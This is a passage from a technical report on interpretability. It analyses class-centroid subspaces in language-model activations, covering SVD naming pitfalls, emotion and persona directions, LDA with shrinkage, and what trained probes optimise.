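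$$\frac1C\operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_W S_B^{+}\right),$$

where $S_W$ and $S_B$ are the within-class and between-class scatter, $S_B^+$ is the pseudoinverse and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The value is zero under complete collapse.

In the first French and German example, the between-class scatter is 4 along the first axis, and the within-class scatter is 36 along the second axis only. The measure is zero despite this within-class scatter because it ignores variation outside the centroid subspace. Moving the French activations to (12, 6) and (−8, −6) raises the within-class scatter along the first axis to 50, and the measure becomes $50/4/2=6.25$. A low value therefore means that the classes are compact inside the subspace, though they may still vary widely outside it.

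Language models move only part of the way towards collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) treats each possible next token as a class. Larger models had much less variation within classes relative to the distances between them, and longer training reduced it further. The centroids also became more equal in length, and the variation in the angles between them correlated with the models' loss on held-out text. But a perfect simplex of $C$ points needs $C-1$ dimensions, so the centroids of the roughly 128,000 tokens in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B can't form one in its 4,096 dimensions.

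Researchers have even less reason to expect collapse for the concepts they usually study with centroids. Training rewards a language model for separating next tokens in its last layer, but doesn't directly reward it for gathering all French activations at one point in a middle layer. The activations for neighbouring character counts clearly overlap. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

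### Equidistant centroids and hierarchies

Under neural collapse, training makes the distances between centroids equal. But sampling noise also produces nearly equal distances, as the calculation for identical classes showed, so we cannot determine the cause from the distances alone.

This problem is central to a debate about how language models represent categories. Earlier work treated contrasts such as male and female as directions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. They studied the unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score its output tokens, and reported that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. They also reported that levels of a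 hierarchy are perpendicular, so the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the vector from "animal" to "mammal".

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both patterns hold trivially in high-dimensional spaces, and they obtained similar results from random data. In the case of the polytopes, any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do.

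The perpendicular hierarchy is more surprising, but plain averages of random vectors produce it too. Give $n$ words independent random vectors $g_i$, whose coordinates are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Let $p$ be the average of all $n$, the "animals", and let $q$ be the average of $m$ of them, the "mammals". Because the vectors are independent, only the products of a vector with itself contribute on average:

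$$\mathbb E[p^\top q]=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i\in\text{mammals}}\mathbb E\lVert g_i\rVert^2=\frac{1}{nm}\,md=\frac dn .$$

The same calculation gives $\mathbb E[p^\top p]=d/n$, so

$$\mathbb E[p^\top(q-p)]=0 .$$

On average, the parent vector is perpendicular to the step from parent to child, and in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between them typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. This requires only that every mammal is also in the list of animals, so any list of words and a random subset of it would give the same result.

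A right angle is evidence of a hierarchy only if it disappears when we assign the words to groups at random. Words left out of the averages provide a better test. If 100 random vectors define a category, each lies about 6.4 standard deviations along the category's direction, but new vectors from the same distribution lie around zero. New members of a real category should also lie well along its direction.

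The objection concerns the geometric evidence, and language models may still represent hierarchies. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for them in intermediate layers without relying on angles. They learned linear maps from a member to its parent, such as from Osaka to Japan, and tested them on other branches of the hierarchy. For places, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for training and Asia and Africa for testing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps found the right parent in 52 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the domain. Using the average activation of each parent's members instead gave 29 to 47 per cent. (The description of these averages mentions no centring, which may explain part of the gap.)

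The hierarchical information occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions, and the subspace differed between domains such as places and organisms. This supports a linear representation of hierarchies but does not show that their levels are perpendicular. It also suggests fitting a separate centroid subspace for each domain.

A hierarchy should appear as unequal distances between class centroids. In the earlier example with cat, dog, car and bus, the squared distance is 4 between cat and dog but 18 between cat and car. With 30 examples per class and unit-variance noise in each of 4,096 coordinates, sampling noise adds about 273 to both squared distances. They become about 277 and 291, so the classes look almost equidistant.

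We can remove this bias by splitting the examples of each class into two halves, A and B, and computing

$$\widehat{D}_{ij}=(\hat\mu_i^A-\hat\mu_j^A)^\top(\hat\mu_i^B-\hat\mu_j^B).$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they cancel and leave the true squared distance. With 1,000 examples per class, the ordinary squared distances would be about 12 and 26, while the split estimates would typically be within 0.5 of the true values, 4 and 18. With 30 examples per class, the split estimates vary by about 9 in either direction, which is too much to tell the two distances apart reliably.

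### Many local regions

If a concept fails several of these checks, a single flat subspace may be the wrong model. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into many regions, each with its own centroid and low-dimensional subspace. They use a *mixture of factor analysers*, a statistical model in which an activation from region $k$ has the form

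$$h=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which activations vary around it, $z$ holds the coordinates along those directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method learns the regions from a large sample of activations without using class labels, then calculates the probability that a given activation came from each region.

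A set of regions can represent the layouts on which centroids fail. In the agreement example, each of the four combinations of subject and verb could have its own region, so each class would consist of two regions. A curve could pass through a chain of regions, each nearly flat.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each layer they studied in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region had ten directions. Some regions corresponded to a single word in different contexts, and others to a broad theme, such as films. Concepts like emotion spanned several neighbouring regions.

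The added flexibility of a mixture of regions requires many more parameters. One region, with its centre and ten directions, has as many parameters as the whole centroid subspace for eleven languages with its offset, and a mixture of 32,000 regions in Llama has about 1.4 billion. Researchers also have to decide afterwards which regions belong to a concept. Appapogu and colleagues kept only the region most closely associated with each concept, so their benchmark does not test how well a group of neighbouring regions would represent a concept.

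An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of single directions and describes each activation with a few of them, so it tends to break a circle into many separate pieces. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces the single directions with small subspaces and describes each activation with a few of those. In Mistral-7B, the centroids of the twelve months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, within one of the learned subspaces, so a single flat subspace was large enough to hold the whole curve, at least for months.

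## Reading the leading singular directions

The first singular direction $u_1$ is the axis along which the centroids of the chosen classes spread out most. Researchers often treat it as the main dimension of the concept and name it after the classes at its two ends. If joy lies at one end and fear at the other, for example, they might call it "pleasantness". Such a name is a hypothesis, because the SVD maximizes spread whether or not the resulting direction has a simple meaning. How plausible the name is depends first on how the centroids are laid out.

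### Ties and rotation

In the example with cat, dog, car and bus, the first direction separates animals from vehicles. Its squared singular value is eight times as large as the next, so the name "animals against vehicles" is safe. The other two directions have equal singular values, so any names for them are arbitrary.

To see why, suppose $u_2$ and $u_3$ have the same squared singular value $\lambda$, and rotate within their plane to $w=\cos\theta\,u_2+\sin\theta\,u_3$. The coordinates of the classes along $u_2$ and along $u_3$ form perpendicular lists, so the cross term vanishes and the squared spread along $w$ is

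$$\lVert M^\top w\rVert^2=\lambda\cos^2\theta+\lambda\sin^2\theta=\lambda .$$

Every direction in the plane fits equally well.

| Direction | cat | dog | car | bus | Squared spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| $(u_2+u_3)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2 |
| $(u_2-u_3)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |

In the third row, cats and cars are at one end and dogs and buses are at the other. Someone who saw only this direction might give it the plausible but meaningless label "solitary versus sociable".

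Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause the same trouble. Suppose two true directions have squared singular values $\lambda_a>\lambda_b$, and sampling noise adds a cross term $e$ between them. The estimated directions then rotate by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2e}{\lambda_a-\lambda_b}.$$

How far noise rotates the leading singular direction depends on the gap between the singular values relative to the noise. With noise $e=0.1$, singular values of 16 and 2 give a rotation of 0.4 degrees, while 2.2 and 2.0 give 22.5 degrees.

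### Equidistant classes

If all $C$ centroids are the same distance $s$ apart, every direction ties. In that case each centred centroid has squared length $s^2(C-1)/(2C)$, and any two have inner product $-s^2/(2C)$, so

$$M^\top M=\frac{s^2}{2}\Big(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

Multiplying this matrix by any list $v$ of $C$ numbers that sum to zero gives $\tfrac{s^2}{2}v$. Every such list, scaled to unit length, is therefore a valid right singular vector. For ten equidistant digits, the first direction could separate even digits from odd, 0–4 from 5–9, or any other five digits from the rest. Sampling noise and small irregularities determine which direction the SVD returns, so only the span of all nine directions is meaningful.

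### Classes in a hierarchy

Suppose the classes form two groups of $k$ each. Let $a$ be the squared length of each centred centroid, $b$ its inner product with another member of its own group, and $c$ its inner product with a member of the other group. The list with $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other is a right singular vector of $M$ (before scaling), and so is any list that contrasts members of a single group. Their squared singular values are

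$$\lambda_{\text{broad}}=a+(k-1)b-kc,\qquad \lambda_{\text{fine}}=a-b .$$

The difference is $k(b-c)$, so the broad split comes first whenever classes resemble members of their own group more than members of the other ($b>c$). The difference then grows with $k$, the number of classes in each group. In the four-class example, $a=5$, $b=3$ and $c=-4$, which gives 16 and 2 as before.

Because of the factor $k$, the singular values depend on the researcher's list of classes. With ten animals and ten vehicles, separated as before, the first squared singular value would be 80 instead of 16, even though the model separates animals from vehicles no better.

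In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain why a trained network might arrange its classes this way. They analysed a deep linear network, which has several layers but none of the nonlinear steps of a real model, as it learned to predict the properties of items. Their smallest example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can both move, and each item also has one property of its own. If we centre these lists of properties, the squared singular values are 2 for the split between animals and plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. The split between animals and plants is stronger because it involves all four items, while the others involve two each.

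When training starts from small random weights, the network's hidden activations take on this structure. The coordinate of item $i$ along the axis for distinction $\alpha$ becomes $\sqrt{s_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha$, where $s_\alpha$ is the singular value of that distinction in the training data and $v_i^\alpha$ is the item's entry in the corresponding singular vector. An SVD of the hidden activations would return the distinctions in the same order as an SVD of the data. The network also learns them in that order, because learning each one takes time roughly proportional to $1/s_\alpha$.

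*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reports a similar sequence in a small transformer trained to predict the next word. The model distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but learned finer categories, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. This makes it plausible that larger language models also have leading directions that separate broad categories, though their activations depend on far more than a table of items and properties.

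Fine contrasts can come before coarse splits. This happens if cat and dog differ from each other more than either differs from the vehicles, so that $b<c$. Saxe and colleagues construct hierarchies in which lower levels come first for this reason. They also describe cross-cutting properties such as male and female, which link items from different branches and can produce a direction that does not follow any branch.

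### Classes on a ring

For weekdays or months, suppose that the inner product of two centred centroids depends only on how many steps apart they are around the ring: $m_i^\top m_j=g(i-j)$, where $g(k)=g(-k)$ and we count modulo $C$. Take a list $v$ with entries $v_j=\cos(2\pi fj/C)$ for a whole number $f$. Substituting $k=i-j$ and expanding the cosine gives

$$\begin{aligned}
(M^\top Mv)_i&=\sum_k g(k)\cos\frac{2\pi f(i-k)}{C}\\
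&=\cos\frac{2\pi fi}{C}\sum_k g(k)\cos\frac{2\pi fk}{C}+\sin\frac{2\pi fi}{C}\sum_k g(k)\sin\frac{2\pi fk}{C}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last sum is zero because the terms for $k$ and $-k$ cancel. So $v$ is a right singular vector, up to scaling, with squared singular value

$$\lambda_f=\sum_k g(k)\cos\frac{2\pi fk}{C}.$$

The sine gives the same $\lambda_f$ as the cosine, so the directions come in pairs, one for each frequency $f$. Seven weekdays give three pairs. Twelve months give five pairs and a single direction, which alternates in sign between neighbouring months and has no matching sine direction.

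On a perfect circle, only the first pair of singular values is nonzero. More often, similarity falls off gradually around the ring, and higher frequencies appear too. Suppose each weekday's vector has length 1 before centring, and its inner product with another day's vector is 0.5 for days one step away, 0.2 for two steps and 0.1 for three. After centring, the squared singular values are 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30, each occurring twice. Saxe and colleagues likewise found that ring-shaped data give waves ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest.

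The second pair of waves for months repeats every six months. The two directions in this pair have equal singular values, so any rotation of them within their plane is equally valid. One rotation gives an axis with June and December at one end and March and September at the other, which looks like a contrast between solstices and equinoxes. Another gives an axis with January and July opposite April and October. Neither axis is evidence of anything beyond the months forming a ring.

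Real rings, such as the one Gupta and colleagues measured for weekdays, are uneven, which breaks the ties slightly. The unevenness and noise then set the orientation of the axes.

### Clear gaps and mixed meanings

Even a large gap between singular values does not guarantee that a direction has a single meaning. Suppose emotions differ in pleasantness $x_c$ and intensity $y_c$, which are uncorrelated across the classes and equally variable. The model encodes them along unit vectors $p$ and $q$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, so the centred centroids are $x_cp+y_cq$. Up to a constant factor, $MM^\top$ is $pp^\top+qq^\top$, and

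$$(pp^\top+qq^\top)(p\pm q)=(1\pm\cos\theta)(p\pm q).$$

The singular directions are therefore $p+q$ and $p-q$ (scaled to unit length), and neither matches pleasantness or intensity. If $\theta$ is 80 degrees, the squared singular values are in the ratio 1.17 to 0.83, far enough apart to distinguish easily in a large sample. The first direction runs from gloomy to excited and the second from panicked to calm. Both would recur in every new sample, yet each mixes the two properties equally, because SVD must return perpendicular directions even when the model's directions for the two properties aren't perpendicular.

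Zhao and Thrampoulidis factorised a table of which words can follow which contexts in two small text datasets, and found that most single directions had no clear meaning. Groups of words with the same signs on the first five to seven directions were easier to interpret, and included past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. This supports reading several directions together, but five directions define 32 sign patterns, so there are many chances to find one that looks meaningful. Rotating directions with nearly equal singular values also changes the patterns.

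### Emotion directions

Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence*, how pleasant they are, and *arousal*, how activated or intense they are. Several groups have looked for these two dimensions in language models, though not all by factorising class centroids.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, came closest to the centroid method. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the leading components of the activations on emotionally neutral text. The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15 per cent.

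For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, positions along the first and second directions correlated with valence at 0.81 and arousal at 0.66, respectively. Rated valence therefore accounts linearly for about 66% of the variance along the first direction, while rated arousal accounts for about 44% along the second. Depending on the layer, arousal also fell on a mixture of the second and third directions, which would be expected if their singular values were close. The evidence supports the name "valence" for the first direction reasonably well. There is also good evidence for an arousal dimension somewhere in the leading subspace, but the second direction does not isolate it.

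A way around this is to stop reading the axes one by one. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, derived emotion vectors from 211,000 labelled texts and ran PCA on those vectors. They then used ridge regression to find the combinations of leading components that best predicted the model's own valence and arousal scores. If $z_c$ holds the coordinates of emotion $c$ and $y_c$ is its score, ridge regression chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

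$$\sum_c(y_c-\beta^\top z_c)^2+\gamma\lVert\beta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ penalises large weights. Rotating the axes within the subspace rotates $z_c$ and $\beta$ together and leaves both terms unchanged. The resulting direction $U_r\beta$ therefore depends only on the subspace, and ties do no harm.

A regression with many components and few emotions can fit almost any score. Sun and colleagues' comparison with human ratings of about 44,000 words and phrases is therefore valuable, because the regression did not use those ratings.

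Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *EMOTIONS WHERE ART THOU*, took the SVD of all the centred sentence activations, then used the centroids only to see where each emotion fell along the components. This finds emotion directions only if emotion is the largest source of variation, so they used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. (PCA on emotion data can even serve the opposite purpose: Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, first subtract each emotion's mean shift, then treat the leading components as unwanted variation between scenarios.)

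Reichman and colleagues inspected the first four components for nine emotion categories in Llama 3.1 8B and named them valence, dominance (a sense of control), approach–avoidance and arousal. The order of the emotions along the first three components was similar across layers, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80. This similarity shows that the components are not specific to one layer, but it does not test whether the names are right.

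Reichman and colleagues describe happiness and fear as lying towards opposite ends of all three of these components, so only the positions of the few remaining emotions distinguish "valence" from "dominance" and "approach". With nine points, a random ordering has a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction with a given scale about 17 per cent of the time. Someone who tries four unrelated scales will find at least one such correlation about half the time. Reichman and colleagues describe the resemblance to psychological dimensions as inexact and say that many components blend several emotional signals.

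Choi and Weber tested their two-dimensional map as a whole instead of naming its axes. They built the map from classifier accuracies, rotated and rescaled it to best fit human valence and arousal ratings, and compared that fit with 2,000 fits made with shuffled emotion labels. The fit was significant at the 5 per cent level in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Chance alone would produce about two such layers in each model.

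Their spectra also show why single axes are a poor basis for names. The 20 emotions in Gemma had an effective dimension of about 17 out of a possible 19, so they were close to equidistant. Classifiers separated most pairs of emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy, so the distances could not differ much. The first eigenvalue was significantly larger than the second in only 16 of the 42 layers.

### Persona directions

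In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the centroid method to characters a model can play. They chose 275 roles, such as pirate, consultant and ghost, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character or still came from an AI with some traits of the role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for these two kinds of answer separately, which gave 377 to 463 centroids per model. They then subtracted the common mean and ran PCA.

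Capturing 70 per cent of the variance among the centroids required 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and evaluator, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. For the second direction, the correlation fell to 0.89 between Qwen and Llama and to below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it fell to 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero with Gemma. Lu and colleagues put question marks after the labels they gave the third direction.

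They interpreted the first direction as similarity to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant. In one of two checks, they projected the default persona's activation, which was not included in the PCA, onto the directions. With the most extreme roles on each direction set to 0 and 1, it lay 0.03 from an end of the first direction, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine. This is a good test because the interpretation implies that the default persona should fall near an end of the first direction, but it could have fallen anywhere along it.

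The other check was to subtract the mean activation of the fully in-character roles from the default persona's activation. At the middle layer, the resulting vector had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first direction in each model. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two can still differ substantially. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means for this axis because the first principal component isn't guaranteed to match the axis in other models.

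The choice of classes probably helped this direction come first. The 275 roles produced at least 377 centroids, so at least 102 of them contributed both an in-character centroid and one in which the model still identified as an AI. This built the contrast between assistant and character into the class list many times. However, a similar direction also came first when the classes were 240 personality traits instead of roles, with assistant-like traits such as calm and conscientious at one end and traits such as flippant and impulsive at the other.

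### A procedure for naming directions

1. **Look at the gaps.** Resample the examples within each class, recompute the singular values, and see how much they vary. If two neighbouring values differ by no more than this variation, treat their directions as one block and do not name them separately.

2. **Refit on separate examples.** Split the examples of each class into two halves, with the same care for parallel data as in the test of held-out accuracy, and compute the directions from each. Ignore differences in sign, since $u$ and $-u$ are equally valid.

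3. **Compare subspaces as well as axes.** If $U_r$ and $U_r'$ are the bases of the same block from the two halves, their overlap is
$$\frac{\lVert U_r^\top U_r'\rVert_F^2}{r},$$
where the numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about $r/d$ for random ones. If one half returned the cat–dog and car–bus axes and the other returned both rotated by 45 degrees, the matching axes would have cosines of only 0.71, but the overlap would be 1. A low overlap means that the block is unstable or that there are too few examples to estimate it.

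4. **Drop classes.** Leave out individual classes and then whole groups, as Appapogu and colleagues did. In the four-class example, removing the bus tilts the first direction by 14 degrees, so "animals against vehicles" survives. Removing both vehicles leaves only cat against dog.

5. **Test the name on new classes.** Write down where some classes absent from the fit should fall, then compute their centroids and check. For "animals against vehicles", a horse should land on one side and a train on the other. For a graded name such as valence, collect ratings for the new classes and correlate them with their positions.

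6. **Account for the search.** If we compared several directions with several rating scales, the best correlation is partly a product of trying so many. To correct for this, shuffle the classes in the ratings, repeat the whole search and record the largest correlation. The real one should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones.

If a direction fails these checks but its block is stable, we can still fit an axis for a chosen property inside the block, as Sun and colleagues did for valence and arousal. We can then test that axis on new classes in the same way.

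## How the result differs from discriminant analysis and trained probes

Unlike the centroid method, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and linear probes take variation within classes into account, so they can return very different directions from the same activations.

### LDA is a centroid SVD after whitening

LDA chooses the direction $w$ that maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter:

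$$\frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top S_W\,w}.$$

Assume for now that $S_W$ has an inverse, and let $S_W^{-1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix whose square is $S_W^{-1}$. In the new coordinates $x=S_W^{-1/2}h$, the within-class scatter is $S_W^{-1/2}S_WS_W^{-1/2}=I$, so the average spread within classes is 1 in every direction. This change of coordinates is *whitening*. Substituting $w=S_W^{-1/2}v$ turns the ratio into

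$$\frac{v^\top S_W^{-1/2}S_B\,S_W^{-1/2}v}{v^\top v}.$$

With equal class sizes, $S_B=MM^\top/C$, so the best $v$ is the first left singular vector of $S_W^{-1/2}M$. LDA is therefore the centroid method with one step before the SVD and one after it:

1. Whiten the centred centroids: $\widetilde M=S_W^{-1/2}M$.
2. Take the SVD: $\widetilde M=\widetilde U\widetilde\Sigma\widetilde V^\top$.
3. Convert each direction back to the original coordinates: $w_i=S_W^{-1/2}\tilde u_i$.

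The directions $w_i$ are perpendicular in the whitened coordinates but usually not in the original ones. There are at most $C-1$ of them, as before.

Whitening can change the order of the directions even when it doesn't change the subspace. In the example with cat, dog, car and bus, the squared singular values were 16 for animals against vehicles and 2 each for cat against dog and car against bus. If the variance within classes is 16, 0.25 and 1 along these three axes, whitening divides the squared singular values by these variances and gives 1, 8 and 2. LDA then puts cat against dog first, because the gap between them is small but large relative to the variance within classes along that axis.

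### When the two subspaces coincide

The columns of $\widetilde M$ and the leading columns of $\widetilde U$ have the same span. Converting back multiplies by $S_W^{-1/2}$ a second time, so

$$\operatorname{span}(w_1,\dots,w_{C-1})=S_W^{-1}\operatorname{span}(M).$$

If we keep all $C-1$ directions, the LDA subspace equals the centroid subspace exactly when $S_W$ maps the centroid subspace to itself. This means that within-class variation inside the centroid subspace is uncorrelated with within-class variation orthogonal to it. Equal within-class variance in every direction is sufficient but not necessary, as the example of the animals and vehicles shows.

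The French and German activations from the beginning of the report show what a correlation does. After the French ones moved to (12, 6) and (−8, −6), the centroid direction was still (1, 0). But the two coordinates now vary together within the French class, and the within-class scatter is

$$S_W=\begin{pmatrix}50&30\\30&36\end{pmatrix}.$$

LDA returns (0.77, −0.64), which is 40 degrees away from the centroid direction. The second coordinate has the same average in each language, but it predicts part of the unwanted variation in the first, so subtracting some of the second coordinate from the first makes the languages easier to separate.

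### A two-class example

With two classes, LDA gives only one direction, $S_W^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. Suppose $\delta=(3,1)$ and both classes are normally distributed, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 9 and 0.25.

Along the mean difference, the centroids are $\sqrt{10}=3.16$ apart. The variance within each class along that direction is

$$\frac{3^2\times9+1^2\times0.25}{10}=8.125,$$

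which is a standard deviation of 2.85. The classes are therefore $3.16/2.85=1.11$ standard deviations apart, and if they are equally common, a threshold halfway between them classifies about 71 per cent of examples correctly.

The LDA direction is $S_W^{-1}\delta=(3/9,\,1/0.25)=(0.33,\,4)$. The separation along it is

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top S_W^{-1}\delta}=\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{9}+\tfrac{1}{0.25}}=\sqrt5\approx2.24,$$

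which gives an accuracy of about 87 per cent. The cosine between the two directions is 0.39, so they are 67 degrees apart. Most of the difference between the means lies along the first axis, but most of the usable evidence about the class lies along the second.

In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) prove that the cosine between $\delta$ and $S_W^{-1}\delta$ is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the *condition number* of $S_W$, its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ divided by its smallest, $\lambda_{\min}$. If $u$ is the unit vector along $\delta$, the cosine is $u^\top S_W^{-1}u$ divided by the length of $S_W^{-1}u$. The numerator is at least $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and the denominator is at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$, which gives the bound. The paper also shows that the two directions coincide only if $\delta$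 is an eigenvector of $S_W$, which is the two-class case of the condition above.

In the example, $\kappa=36$, so the lemma guarantees a cosine of only 0.028, far below the actual 0.39. A sharper bound is available. Let $A=S_W^{-1}$ have eigenvalues between $m$ and $K$. Each eigenvalue $a$ satisfies $(a-m)(K-a)\ge0$, so

$$(m+K)\,u^\top Au\;\ge\;\lVert Au\rVert^2+mK\;\ge\;2\sqrt{mK}\,\lVert Au\rVert .$$

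Dividing by $(m+K)\lVert Au\rVert$ shows that the cosine is at least $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. This lower bound is 0.32 in the example, and a mean difference of (6, 1) attains it. Pham and colleagues use their lemma to argue that the two directions are strongly aligned when the condition number is bounded, but the bound has to be very small. An angle of 30 degrees or less is guaranteed only if $\kappa$ is at most 3. With a condition number of 10,000, which is possible for activations with a few dominant components, the directions can be 89 degrees apart.

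### Why LDA needs shrinkage

So far we have assumed that we know $S_W$ exactly, but in practice we estimate it from $N$ activations around $C$ centroids. The estimate has rank at most $N-C$, so it has no inverse if the activations have more than $N-C$ dimensions. The examples of each class then appear not to vary along some directions, and LDA's ratio is infinite along any of these directions where the class means differ.

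Suppose the French activations are (1, 0) and (3, 8), and the German ones are (−1, 0) and (−3, −8). Each activation differs from its class centroid, (2, 4) or (−2, −4), by ±(1, 4). There is no within-class variation along (4, −1), so both French activations score 4 along it and both German ones score −4. This direction separates the four examples perfectly, but with only two per class, that tells us very little about how it would separate new ones.

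The two identical classes with 30 examples each in 4,096 dimensions are a more realistic case. The variation within the classes spans 58 dimensions and is zero in the other 4,038. The difference between the centroids is entirely noise, but almost 99 per cent of its squared length lies in those 4,038 dimensions. LDA would therefore find a direction along which all the examples in each class fall on a single point, with the two points about 16 noise standard deviations apart. It would classify new examples no better than chance.

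*Shrinkage* prevents this by mixing the estimate with a scatter that is equal in every direction:

$$S_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\,S_W+\gamma\,\tau I,\qquad \tau=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_W)}{d}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per coordinate and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary LDA. At $\gamma=1$, whitening rescales every coordinate by the same factor, which leaves the centroid method. The centroid method is thus LDA with complete shrinkage, and intermediate values of $\gamma$ give compromises between the two.

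For two classes, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the same family as $(S_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, with $\gamma=\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$. In the two-class example $\tau$ is 4.625, and the family runs as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Angle from the mean difference | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 67° | 2.24 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 62° | 2.13 | 86% |
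| $\tau=4.625$ | 25° | 1.30 | 74% |
| very large (mean difference) | 0° | 1.11 | 71% |

Shrinkage only lowers the accuracy here because the table uses the true variances. It helps when the variances are estimates, since LDA divides by them and gives too much weight to any direction whose variance is badly underestimated. The best amount depends on the data, so we should choose it by accuracy on held-out examples. When comparing models, it is safer to express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, since Sadeghi and Becker found that $\tau$ was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

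### What a trained probe optimises

A softmax classifier, the usual linear probe for several classes, gives each class a weight vector $q_c$ and an intercept $k_c$, and predicts

$$p(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(q_c^\top h+k_c)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_{j}^\top h+k_{j})}.$$

The vectors $q_c$ are the rows of its weight matrix, and one can treat their span as a subspace for the concept. Moving an activation perpendicular to this span changes none of the predicted probabilities. But training does not optimise the span as such. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

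$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log p(c_i\mid h_i)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_c\lVert q_c\rVert^2 ,$$

where $c_i$ is the correct class of example $i$. If the other directions already predict the class well, the probe has little reason to use one more, even if the class means differ along it.

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_c$ to zero shows what the weights are made of. Let $y_{ic}$ be 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{ic}$ be the predicted probability. Then

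$$q_c=\frac{1}{\rho N}\sum_i(y_{ic}-p_{ic})\,h_i .$$

Each activation contributes to the row $q_c$ with a weight equal to the probe's prediction error for class $c$. An example that the probe classifies correctly and confidently therefore contributes almost nothing, whereas every example of a class counts equally towards its centroid. Each example's errors sum to zero over the classes, so the rows $q_c$ also sum to zero and span at most $C-1$ dimensions.

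The same formula explains why the span depends on the penalty $\rho$:

- With a very strong penalty, the weights are close to zero and the intercepts make every prediction equal to the class shares $\pi_c$. The formula then gives $q_c\approx\pi_c(\mu_c-\mu)/\rho$. These are the columns of the COV estimator up to scale, so the probe recovers the centroid subspace.
- With a weak penalty, plenty of data and normally distributed classes that share a covariance, the rows approach $S_W^{-1}\mu_c$ plus a vector common to all classes. Their differences span the LDA subspace.
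- With a vanishing penalty and classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly, the weights grow without limit. For two classes, their direction approaches the one with the largest *margin*, the gap between the nearest examples of the two classes.

The last case is common in interpretability work, because a boundary can almost always separate the classes when there are fewer training examples than dimensions. In the example with four activations, the largest margin is along (1, 0), where the nearest French and German activations are 2 apart. The mean difference points along (0.45, 0.89), 63 degrees away. The direction of a logistic probe, the two-class version of the softmax classifier, therefore turns as the penalty weakens, here by up to 63 degrees, so anyone who reports a probe direction needs to report the penalty too.

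### Filters and patterns

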